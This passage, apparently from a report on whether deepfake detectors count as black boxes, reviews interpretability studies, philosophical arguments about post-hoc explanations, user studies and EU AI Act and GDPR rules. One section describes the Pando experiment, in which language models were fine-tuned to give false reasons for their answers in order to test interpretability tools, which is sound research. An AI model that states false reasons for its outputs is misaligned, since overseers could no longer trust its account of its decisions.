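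As a fault grows, the activations trace a path through activation space. Sahoo and Junkin call this path a manifold and measured three of its properties. Its intrinsic dimensionality is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation. Its curvature is the average size of the second differences along the path. For example, an activation that goes from 0 to 1 to 2 changes in a straight line, so its second difference is 2 − (2 × 1) + 0 = 0. If it goes from 0 to 1 to 4 instead, the second difference is 2. Selectivity, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average strength of the correlation between an activation and the fault's severity.

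In the earliest layer, selectivity was only 0.1 to 0.2. In the fourth of the five layers, it reached about 0.5 for warping and blur. Warping varied along three or four directions in that layer, but often along only about one in the last. Mismatched colour had little effect until the final layers.

Of the 16,384 features in the autoencoder, a few hundred correlated above 0.5 with the severity of a fault, and more than 80% correlated below 0.2. Sahoo and Junkin named very few of the features. They called one in the third layer a "warping detector" because it was active mainly for strongly distorted faces. They linked another, in the fourth layer, to blur because its weights favoured smooth patterns over fine detail. They also found that adding faults to genuine faces activated some of the same units that fakes activate, so these units seem to respond to the faults themselves.

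To test whether selected features affected the decision, Sahoo and Junkin added a multiple of them to the activations. Accuracy rose, peaking at a multiple of about 1.5, and fell when they subtracted the features. This is evidence that the features influence the score. But if they added the same amount to every picture, the effect would be similar to lowering the threshold for calling a picture fake, which can also improve accuracy if the detector was missing fakes. A comparison with random directions of the same size would have helped.

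They also intervened on whole layers and found that the output changed most for the earliest block, which scored about 50, compared with 13 for the last. They take this to mean that most of the forensic evidence is in the early layers. But a change to an early layer passes through all the later ones, so it could have a large effect even if the early layer had no special role in detecting forgeries.

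Sahoo and Junkin give no figure for how much of the decision their features explain. They report that the rebuilt activations differed from the originals by less than 5%, but the missing part might strongly affect the score. An assessor could check by passing the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network and comparing the resulting score with the original.

Another concern is that the autoencoder has 16,384 features but only 500 pictures, or more than 32 features per picture, so it could learn to rebuild those pictures without finding features that apply to other faces. The low error partly answers this concern because it was measured on activations held out from training. The reported sparsity is also inconsistent, with 5% to 15% of the features active for a typical picture according to the main text, but 20.8% according to the appendix.

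### A vocabulary of real and fake features

Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, studied a more conventional detector, an Xception network trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of genuine videos and four kinds of manipulated ones. They wanted to recover its "semantic vocabulary", the set of concepts it uses to tell real faces from fake ones. They applied the method of Doumanoglou and colleagues, which works roughly as follows:

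1. Run the detector on its training images and record the activations x at each position after the 12th block of layers.
2. Learn a decoding direction w and a threshold b for each of 16 concepts. A concept counts as present at a position if w · x − b is above zero. The training favours directions that assign each position to only a few concepts.
3. Estimate each concept's encoding direction from the positions where it is present, using s = cov(x, w · x) / var(w · x). This is the average change in the activations when the decoded amount of the concept rises by one.
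4. Shift the activations to a point where all 16 concepts are exactly at their thresholds, and adjust the directions so that the detector is as undecided as possible there.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 together until the directions settle. Step 4 connects the concepts to the detector's decision. Without it, the method might find 16 clear visual patterns that don't affect the score. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with three planted concepts and recovered all three.

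Vanian and colleagues tried between 12 and 24 concepts before choosing 16. To name them, they combined three kinds of evidence: whether pushing the activations along the encoding direction made "real" or "fake" more likely, which part of the face the concept overlapped with, and what the five images with the strongest activation looked like. They named 15 of the 16, with labels such as "fake-mouth" and "real-nose".

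Names such as "fake-forehead" give a location and a verdict, but like a heat map, they don't identify the fault. Some names also describe their concepts only loosely. The "fake-forehead" concept overlapped most with hair, was present in almost every image, real or fake, and had little effect on the output.

Vanian and colleagues give the 16th concept sensitivity scores of 0.98 for "real" and 0.79 for "fake", on a scale from −1 to 1, even though it was not present in any image. It is strange for the same change in activations to favour both answers in a two-way choice. The scores also show that a detector can react strongly to activations that no photograph in the collection produces, so a strong reaction doesn't prove that the detector uses a concept on actual faces.

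#### What the interventions confirmed

In their main test, Vanian and colleagues split the activations for an image into a neutral base and the amounts u of the 16 concepts. They then combined the base of one image with the concepts of another:

X_new = X_base(first image) + S × u(second image)

where S contains the encoding directions. The detector gave this mixture the same label as the second image 87.34% of the time. If they drew the pairs at random from the test set, where about 78% of the images are fake, two images would have the same true label about 66% of the time. An intervention with no effect would therefore have scored about 66%, provided the detector was accurate. The concepts clearly carry much of the information behind the label, but the result is less impressive than it first seems.

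They also corrected 99.8% of the detector's mistakes by adding or removing concepts. For this test, they knew the right answer and chose changes that would push the detector towards it, so the result shows that the concepts can control the label, but not that the concepts caused the original mistakes.

A third test changed concepts one after another in 20 images, and on average the outputs moved in the expected direction. In one example, the changes that moved the output from "fake" to "real" included removing "fake-mouth" and "fake-skin" and adding "real-eyes". Vanian and colleagues say they used only concepts with a sensitivity above 0.9, but "fake-skin" and "real-eyes" scored 0.88 and 0.84.

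#### What stayed unexplained

The method can split the detector's output for an image into a contribution from each concept and a residual that no concept explains. Vanian and colleagues chart this residual for only one image and give no average, so the unexplained share of a typical decision is unknown. It probably isn't zero, because they needed about 25 dimensions to capture just over 90% of the variation in the activations after the 12th block, and 16 directions can't cover all of those.

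The data on the four kinds of manipulation suggest that something important may be missing. Two of the four are DeepFakes, a face-swapping method, and NeuralTextures. The table gives the share of test images in which a concept was present.

| Concept | Genuine | DeepFakes | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-nose | 91.8% | 5.4% | 83.5% |
| Real-eyes | 84.3% | 6.5% | 80.2% |
| Fake-mouth | 13.0% | 81.7% | 14.9% |
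| Fake-nose | 1.1% | 91.4% | 3.1% |
| Fake-eyes | 8.7% | 70.1% | 11.3% |

The concept vocabulary separates DeepFakes from genuine images very well, but NeuralTextures images have nearly the same concepts as genuine ones. The detector either misses most of these fakes or recognises them by something other than which concepts are present, such as a concept's strength or the unexplained residual. An examiner with a flagged NeuralTextures video would probably get little help from the list of concepts.

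Vanian and colleagues conclude that concept-based methods can explain a black-box detector. Such partial understanding does not by itself settle whether the detector should get a new label. The concepts are also specific to one network and one dataset, so an assessor would have to repeat the work for the example detector.

### What internal access adds

Neither deepfake study could compare its features with a known correct answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) created known answers by planting decision rules in models. The experiment addresses whether looking inside a model reveals more than asking it questions. It concerns language models, not image detectors, but any assessor with access to a detector's parameters faces the same question.

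Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. Each input described something through ten named fields, such as a car's colour, price and horsepower, and the tree used one to four of them. The researchers trained a third of the models to state the true reasons for their answers, a third to state false reasons that cited other fields, and a third to give no reasons.

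An automated analyst then received ten inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with the model's stated reasons or the output of one internal tool. One language model guessed the rule, and another applied it to 90 new inputs. Accuracy is the share of the new inputs on which the analyst predicted the model's answer.

#### The bound

Zhong and colleagues first prove a limit on what an internal tool can contribute. Let D be the queries and answers, V the stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

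0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer beyond what the analyst already knows. If I is 0.02 (using natural logarithms), the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the queries and stated reasons already reveal the whole rule, I is zero and the tool can't improve accuracy.

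The bound applies to a predictor that uses its information perfectly. A real analyst may overlook a pattern in the ten answers, and a tool that points it out could help more than the bound allows, without supplying new information.

#### The results

| Information besides the ten answers | No training in reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
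| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Relevance patching uses a modified backward calculation similar to LRP. Circuit tracing follows influence from one internal feature to the next.

When the models gave true reasons, asking for those reasons worked better than any internal tool. When the reasons were false or missing, relevance patching improved accuracy by about four or five points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any column.

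Relevance patching was more useful for finding which fields mattered than for predicting answers. For models without training in reasons, it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. The analyst still had to work out the rule's thresholds, such as the price at which the answer changed. For trees that used four fields, accuracy in predicting answers was only 60.8% with relevance patching, compared with 57.2% without any tool.

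Internal access helped more when queries were scarce. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching added about ten points for models that gave false reasons or none. This matters less to the owner of a detector, who can run it as often as necessary. A simple program built for decision trees, the kind of hidden rule these models used, also reached 78.5% on the models with false reasons without looking inside them, so a good guess about the kind of rule helped about as much there as the best internal tool.

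To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined 80 of the models that made decisions about cars. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in the scores from relevance patching, but only 0.1% of the variation in those from the version of the sparse autoencoder in the table. The scores from some other tools depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of whether the model used it.

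The autoencoders may have failed partly because the researchers used ready-made ones for the original Gemma model, which may have lacked features for rules that the models learned afterwards. Both deepfake studies instead learned their features from the detector's own activations. Language inputs with ten named fields are also very different from an image of 150,528 colour values. Still, anyone who offers sparse features as an explanation of a detector should have to show that they predict its decisions better than ordinary queries and gradients do.

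### Several accounts of the same network

Even a successful set of interventions may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different algorithms can produce this result. A network could check for "either input, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

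The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute the right answer on their own. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logical steps such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for parts of the network that might carry them out. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding units. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In a wider set of experiments, no network had exactly one interpretation by the circuit method, and larger networks generally had more. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations but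 did not eliminate the ambiguity.

In a dispute over a flagged video, each side's expert could therefore present a different account of the network, and both accounts could pass the standard tests. The same objection applies to the deepfake studies. Vanian and colleagues chose 16 concepts as a compromise, and a search for 24 might have divided the detector's activations differently.

One of several replies that Méloux and colleagues discuss is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This seems reasonable for a developer who wants to fix a fault, since any explanation that leads to a working repair will do. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know the actual reason the detector flagged something.

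Others would still require a single explanation but make the tests stricter. For example, an explanation might have to cover all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any part. Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough, because simplicity didn't identify a unique explanation in the experiments. Méloux and colleagues also mention combining many different tests, as neuroscientists do, and concede that a unique explanation may be unattainable. They note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

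These networks are small, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but they say someone would have to demonstrate this. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers.

However, input size matters: a face-forgery detector can receive any photograph, which leaves more ways to test competing explanations than XOR does. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so once two explanations agree on all four, no further input can distinguish them. If one expert says that the detector responds to the edge of the mouth and another says that it responds to compression, they can sharpen the edge, change the compression and see whose prediction is right. If two explanations agree on every photograph and differ only in which units perform the computation, the difference would matter to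 a researcher, but hardly to the person in the video.

An assessor can look for such disagreements by using a version of the stability test and learning the directions several times, with different random starting values and numbers of concepts. Where the runs disagree, the assessor can construct photographs for which the runs predict different scores, then run the detector on those photographs.

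## Deciding whether an explanation changes the classification

Suppose the company that sells the example detector adds a heat map to every flag, and the map passes the removal, stability and randomisation tests. The company now advertises the detector as a white box. A critic replies that it is still a black box because its 25 million parameters haven't changed. More testing won't settle the dispute, because both sides accept the test results but disagree about whether an explanation produced after a decision can change what kind of model the detector is.

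### Understandable by itself

The critic can cite Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who call a model transparent only if it is understandable by itself and attribute interpretability to the model's design. In their terms, a post-hoc explanation can make a non-interpretable model explainable but not transparent. The heat map doesn't change the network's design, so by this definition the detector is still a black box.

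Rudin makes the stronger claim that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". By an explanation she means a separate model meant to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. If that model computed exactly what the original does, it would equal the original. People would then need only the explanation, and the original would have been interpretable all along. An explanation of a real black box therefore has to misrepresent it somewhere. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so users who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

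Rudin's best example is a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica built to explain the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting rearrest. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't, so even if their predictions agree, she would call the imitation a summary of predictions, not an explanation.

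Rudin also complains that heat maps leave out too much. She shows a picture of a dog whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. With a real-or-forged detector, the heat maps for the two labels can be identical. The detector's evidence for "real" is −z, and the slope of −z for any pixel is the slope of z with the sign reversed, so a heat map that shows only the size of each slope doesn't change with the label.

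In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) is concerned with people who want to contest a decision. He writes about language models, but his objection to post-hoc explanations applies equally to detectors. Suppose LIME ranks the mouth highest for a flagged video, and the owner's expert proves that the mouth is genuine. The company can still leave the flag in place, because the expert has refuted only LIME's approximation of the detector. Leonelli claims that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind an output. This claim is too strong, since Shapley values come from the detector's own scores and add up to the score in question. But this relationship doesn't oblige the company to withdraw the flag.

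Leonelli would have a Bayesian network, a diagram of named variables and the probabilities that connect them, make the decision. The language model would only read the input and write up the result. He admits that nobody has solved the problem of translating ordinary language into the named variables. Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness, because a network that nobody understands supplies the concept values.

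### What the fidelity argument rules out

An explanation can be exact and still cover only part of a computation, but Rudin's argument treats "completely faithful" as if it meant "complete". The 49 values behind the example detector's Grad-CAM map, taken before the ReLU, add up exactly to z when combined with a constant. The map still can't replace the network, because the network has to compute the features that go into it. Similarly, if greying out the mouth lowers the score from 0.77 to 0.4, that is a fact about the detector, but it reveals very little about how the network works.

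Rudin could reply that she was discussing models that imitate the whole black box, not individual facts about it. That is fair, but it means her argument doesn't apply to every post-hoc explanation. She could also repeat her objection that incomplete explanations may give too little detail to make sense. That is also fair, but whether an incomplete explanation is useful would then have to be tested case by case.

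The argument also treats fidelity (matching the detector's outputs) and faithfulness (matching its computation) as the same thing. A surrogate with perfect fidelity gives the same output as the detector for every input, so it could replace the detector, but it could still compute those outputs differently, as Rudin's own COMPAS example suggests. A surrogate that also reproduced the computation would be a second copy of the network, with 25 million parameters, and would explain nothing. Rudin has shown that no account of a black box can be complete, exact and understandable at once. This follows almost directly from the meaning of "black box", and it does not rule out understandable accounts that are incomplete or slightly inexact.

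Her point about 90% agreement is weaker. An operator can run the surrogate and the detector on the same connection and ignore the surrogate for that alert if they disagree. The errors that matter are those where both models give the same output for different reasons. Jacobs and colleagues' three-question tree matched the VPN network on every test case and still had the wrong rule, so even a perfect agreement rate could not reveal the error.

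### Useful simplifications

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explanations that give up some exactness. He first restates the objection in what he considers its best form:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the black box.
2. It represents the black box imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

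Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientific models have the same faults and people learn from them. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law still helps students understand gases. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction, and these false assumptions make the relevant pattern visible. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also answers Rudin by comparing explanations of black boxes with scientific idealisations. She wants to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

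Fleisher names three signs that an idealisation is helpful rather than a plain mistake: it makes the model simple enough to follow, it marks some factors as unimportant by giving them an obviously false value such as zero, and it directs attention to one causal pattern among many. LIME does all three when it gives the background of a photograph a coefficient of zero and keeps the mouth. Fleisher admits that these signs aren't conclusive and that a model must also make successful predictions.

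That last condition matters most for detectors. Physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, but LIME fits a new formula to every photograph, so nobody knows in advance where a particular formula will fail. Fleisher takes an explanation to be information about causal patterns, in which changing one thing reliably changes another. This suggests a remedy, because an assessor can check such a pattern by making the change.

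By this standard, the tree for the VPN network was a mistake, because changing the three bytes it identified had no effect. The tree for the intrusion detector Kitsune looks more like an idealisation. It left out most of the detector's computation, but spacing out the packets lowered the anomaly scores as the tree predicted.

A sceptic could still object that the false parts of an idealisation only make it convenient, and that any understanding comes from the true parts. An assessor can accept this. If the coefficient for the mouth passes the test and the zero for the background is only roughly right, the assessor can rely on the mouth coefficient and describe the background zero as approximate.

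Fleisher's definitions are looser than those of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. He calls a model transparent to a person who can understand it to a sufficient degree, without requiring that it be understandable "by itself". A good enough explanation might therefore make the example detector transparent to an analyst. But he defines a system as "explainable" if it has an explanation that lets someone understand why it made a decision. Understanding one flag requires much less than understanding the whole detector, so even under Fleisher's definitions a heat map would normally make the detector only explainable, not transparent.

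### If someone found a short, exact account

Suppose a researcher discovered that answering five questions about named measurements gives the same label as the example detector for every possible photograph. Fleisher concedes that such a surrogate would make the original unnecessary, although he thinks this level of accuracy is impossible for many deep networks. The discovery would raise the question of whether the detector had been a black box until then, or had never been one and people had not yet understood it.

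Rudin describes a black box as a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, so a detector that someone later explains never was one. Humphreys proposes that opacity is relative to a person and a time, which means the detector was a black box until someone found the explanation. In the same way, a message in a simple cipher is unreadable until someone finds the key, though the message itself doesn't change. Humphreys' version is more practical for an assessor because nobody can realistically prove that a large network has no short explanation. Assessors who use it should date their judgment when they label a detector a black box.

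The five questions would reveal the rule, but not how 25 million parameters carry it out. In Creel's terms, they would provide functional transparency without structural transparency. The missing structural transparency would matter little to someone disputing a flag. If the questions give the detector's label for every possible photograph, they also show what label the detector would have given if the mouth had been sharper.

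The condition "every possible photograph" is hard to meet, though. With 256 levels for each colour value, the detector can receive 256^150,528 different images, and any test set covers only a tiny fraction of them. To support a claim about all of them, a researcher would need a mathematical proof, or at least a great many failed attempts to find an exception.

Bad detectors are probably the most likely to have a short explanation. If a network flags every picture with a pale square in the corner and passes nearly everything else, one sentence describes it almost completely. That sentence would make the detector far easier to understand, but it would also show that nobody should use it.

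### Enough for the user's purpose

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argues that users can still benefit from them. A radiologist's account of a diagnosis may not match what happened in her brain either, and hospitals rely on such accounts every day.

In an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when it supplied heat maps than when they used the black box alone. Specialists who saw the explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. This is good evidence that heat maps can be useful even if the network itself remains opaque.

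They also report contrary findings. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that explanations sometimes made teams of people and AI perform worse. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations could increase automation bias, the habit of following a machine without checking. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that explanations with no real content can produce as much self-reported trust as genuine ones. Hatherley and colleagues suggest countermeasures, such as making users wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation. Because the results are so mixed, a seller can't just cite the research in general and has to show that this heat map helps these analysts.

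The comparison with human experts is less convincing. Hatherley and colleagues ask why critics hold explanations of AI to a higher standard than explanations from people, which are often biased too. One answer is that a higher standard is achievable for AI. Anyone with access to a detector can test it in minutes on a thousand copies of the same scan, each with one small change, whereas a radiologist would get tired or remember the previous copy.

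In a footnote, they discuss a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money, although the real reason is a fear of losing influence. Lack of money may be a good justification, but the manager would still refuse if money turned up. The same can happen when a separate language model writes the reasons for a flag. Suppose the explanation mentions an earring that merges into the hair, and the image's owner produces the original file, in which the earring is fine. If the score never depended on the earring, the detector will flag the new file as well.

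Hatherley and colleagues still call systems like the detector black boxes and say that explanations are no "silver bullet". They therefore agree with Barredo Arrieta and colleagues about the classification. They disagree with the conclusion Rudin draws from it, that people should stop using explained black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Hatherley and colleagues are mainly concerned with medicine, where the person giving an explanation usually wants the person receiving it to get things right. Bordt, Finck and colleagues call such a context cooperative in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They include medical diagnosis to a degree, though debugging and scientific research are the typical cases. In an adversarial context, the two sides have opposing interests. When a bank refuses a loan, the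 applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank benefits from an explanation that nobody can challenge.

A dishonest bank could mislead people without lying. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions are so ambiguous that the provider can choose among many, and that outsiders can't detect the choice. The earlier two-region example shows how this might work for a forged face. LIME's coefficients changed with the weighting of the altered copies, and the jaw line's total Shapley value fell when the analyst split it in two. A company that expects to be challenged over the jaw line could choose the settings that make the jaw line look least important, and defend each setting as normal practice.

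Bordt and colleagues consider tabular data with dozens or hundreds of features for each person. The provider probably has even more freedom with images, because there is no standard way to divide a face into regions or to fill in the regions the program hides.

They also doubt that an outside examiner can solve the problem by testing the explanations. At best, the examiner can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more, they say, would usually do better to test the decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant.

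This objection is slightly overstated, because an explanation can help an examiner decide what to test even if it turns out to be wrong. In the VPN case, the researchers would hardly have thought of testing the recording format without the tree. But they produced the explanation themselves and had no stake in the detector's reputation, so the objection is strongest against explanations from the company and much weaker when the other side's expert uses the same method.

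A cooperative context can also become adversarial. A hospital and its supplier cooperate while improving a tumour detector, but may become opponents if a missed tumour leads to a lawsuit. A seller showing heat maps to a possible buyer is already in a partly adversarial position, because a reassuring heat map helps the sale whether or not it is faithful. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to leave the deployer no discretion must forbid black boxes and require models that are interpretable or otherwise constrained.

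### Whether explanations help people predict the output

If an explanation gives people some understanding of a detector, they should be able to predict what it will do. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin (2021), which found that explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed.

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, got a less favourable result. He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. All of them saw the same application, with six facts such as the amount, the duration and the applicant's years in employment. He divided them into four groups of 100:

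- One group received no explanation.
- Another received the complete rule of a simple model, which adds up points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold.
- A third received Shapley values for the decision of a small neural network.
- The last received two counterfactuals for the same network, showing how far the amount or the duration would have to change for the bank to say yes.

The simple model and the network were about equally accurate. Participants rated their understanding and then answered two questions on each of three subjects. The first three rows of the table give the average number of correct answers, out of 2. The last row gives participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well they could predict the algorithm's output for another application.

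| | No explanation | Complete rule | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this fact count for or against you? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| What change would improve your chances? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen if other facts were different? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Self-rated ability to predict | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |

Shapley values made people more confident that they could predict the algorithm, but their predictions were no better than those of people given no explanation. Counterfactuals also raised confidence, but predictions got worse. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention to the amount and the duration, while the questions in the third row concerned property and previous loans.

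Each explanation helped most with the question it answered directly. Shapley values show which facts counted for and against the applicant, and the group that saw them did best in the first row. It makes sense that the people who saw the complete rule had an advantage, because they could look up the answers to all six questions. A summary of one decision leaves out some of the information needed to do that.

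Some correct answers were also strange. Asking for 3,500 euros instead of 1,500 improved the chance of approval, which may be why people without an explanation averaged only 0.49 in the second row, compared with the 1 they would have got by choosing at random between the two substantive answers. This makes the test harder than usual but also more informative, because people couldn't succeed by common sense alone. The decisions of a forgery detector that relies on a shortcut would be just as hard to guess.

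These were preliminary results about an imaginary loan, and John-Mathews acknowledges that a transparent model isn't always available, for example in image detection. A points table for 150,528 colour values would be impractical. But his method would transfer easily. An assessor could show one group of analysts the detector's labels with heat maps, another group the labels alone, and a third group the labels with heat maps taken from other photographs. All three would then predict the labels of new pictures. If the group with the real maps doesn't predict better than the group with the borrowed ones, analysts may feel reassured by the maps without learning anything about the detector, which would be easy to miss with confidence ratings alone.

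### Where the two categories meet

The arguments so far depend on a clear line between transparent models and models with an explanation attached. Lipton, who drew that line, says it is not absolute. Some post-hoc methods are meant to show what a model's parameters mean, and knowing that is part of transparency.

The example detector shows how thin the line can be. Its last two steps average each of the 2,048 grids and then add up the weighted averages. A developer could reverse the order, adding up the weighted grids at each position first and then averaging the 49 results:

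z = b + Σ w_k × [ (1/49) Σ A_k(i, j) ] = b + (1/49) Σ [ Σ w_k × A_k(i, j) ]

Here b is the network's constant. Both versions give each photograph the same score. In the first version, the map of 49 values is a post-hoc explanation that somebody has to calculate separately. In the second, the network produces the map on the way to its score, as a BagNet does. If the classification depended on how the map was produced, swapping two lines of code would turn part of a black box into a white box.

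But the swap doesn't help anyone understand the 2,048 features, which make the detector a black box in either version. The assessor should therefore focus less on when someone produced an explanation than on how much of the decision process it covers and whether people can follow it. By that standard, the critic is right about the company's heat map, and would still be right if the map came from inside the network.

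Mapping the internal features is the hardest case to classify, because it is post-hoc work that aims at transparency. If researchers could name all 2,048 features, show that the names were right and explain how the earlier layers compute them, the detector would be decomposable and no longer a black box. The black-box label still fits in Vanian and colleagues' study, which has 16 concepts and an unknown residual.

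Even a complete map would not show that a flagged face is forged. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy tests compare a model's predictions with the world, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither checks whether the model works the way the world does. They are writing about scientific models, and apply the point to detailed accounts of a network's internal circuits too. A detector might catch every fake from one phone app, and a perfectly faithful explanation might trace each flag to the pale square, but the square would not be what makes those faces forgeries. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic about using post-hoc explanations in science, but leaves open how to measure faithfulness when the goal is to understand the world rather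 than the model.

None of these authors classified all of the cases below, so the table applies their arguments to the example detector. The third row differs from the second because the surrogate now makes the decisions. Its fidelity to the old network no longer matters, and the assessor has to measure the surrogate's accuracy instead. The assessor also has to check any program that supplies the surrogate with measurements.

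| Case | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Rudin | Hatherley and colleagues | Bordt and colleagues | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map added | Black box | Black box, but explainable if the map helps its users | Black box; the map may help developers, but not a person disputing a flag with the company that made it | Black box with a post-hoc explanation |
| Surrogate added | Black box with a summary of its predictions | Black box, but explainable if users predict it better | Black box; the company can choose the surrogate that suits it | Black box with a post-hoc explanation |
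| Surrogate replaces the detector | White box, if it is small and its inputs have plain meanings | White box on the same conditions | White box on the same conditions, and the safer choice between opponents | Transparent, if simulatable and decomposable |
| Separate model writes the reasons | Black box | Black box; the text may help a user to check the picture | Black box; the text is worth little in a dispute | Black box with an explanation that may be unfaithful |
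| Internal features partly mapped | Black box | Black box, explainable as far as the map goes | Black box; the map's value depends on who made it and whether the other side can repeat the work | Partly decomposable |

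## Writing the verdict for a court, a regulator or an auditor

A judge deciding whether to admit a photograph, or a regulator checking a police force's software, works under rules that rarely depend on whether a detector is a black box or a white box. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use, EU data-protection law focuses on whether people can challenge a decision, and the proposed American rule on AI evidence is about reliability.

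### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that qualify as high-risk. One such use is evaluating the reliability of evidence for law-enforcement authorities in a criminal investigation or prosecution. The European Commission's examples, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, include tools police use to check whether pictures are deepfakes.

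The same network may fall outside this category if the police use it for a different purpose. The Service Desk excludes systems that sort child sexual abuse material into new images, known images and deepfakes to help investigators decide what to look at first, because this sorting doesn't evaluate the images as evidence. A detector used by a newspaper or a defendant's own expert would also fall outside the category, because neither works for law enforcement. An assessor therefore can't tell from the code alone whether a detector is high-risk.

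The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) still expects the guidelines to influence regulators. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*.

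The duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for Annex III systems, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. For high-risk AI built into products under EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a later date, 2 August 2028. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period, so a detector that police buy early may remain exempt from the duties for longer.

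Once the duties apply, Article 13 will require the seller to make a high-risk detector transparent enough for the police to interpret its output and use it properly. The seller must also provide instructions that cover the detector's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. The article does not require anyone to be able to follow the network's calculations. A Grad-CAM heat map could help the seller comply, especially if the instructions explain that the map covers only the last steps of the network, but the seller would still have to provide the information about accuracy.

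Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to an explanation. Suppose the police drop a complaint because the detector flagged the complainant's video. The complainant could ask them to explain the detector's role and the main elements of their decision. The police could probably answer by describing the procedure: which file they tested, the score and threshold, and who reviewed the flag. A heat map might support this answer, but it would not show how much the police had relied on the flag.

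Other laws can restrict the right in Article 86, which may matter in a criminal investigation. Lawyers could also disagree about when the right takes effect, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on sellers. But the right covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems in Annex III, so the complainant shouldn't count on it before December 2027.

### The right to challenge an automated decision

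The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22), a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, clarified what this means. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor.

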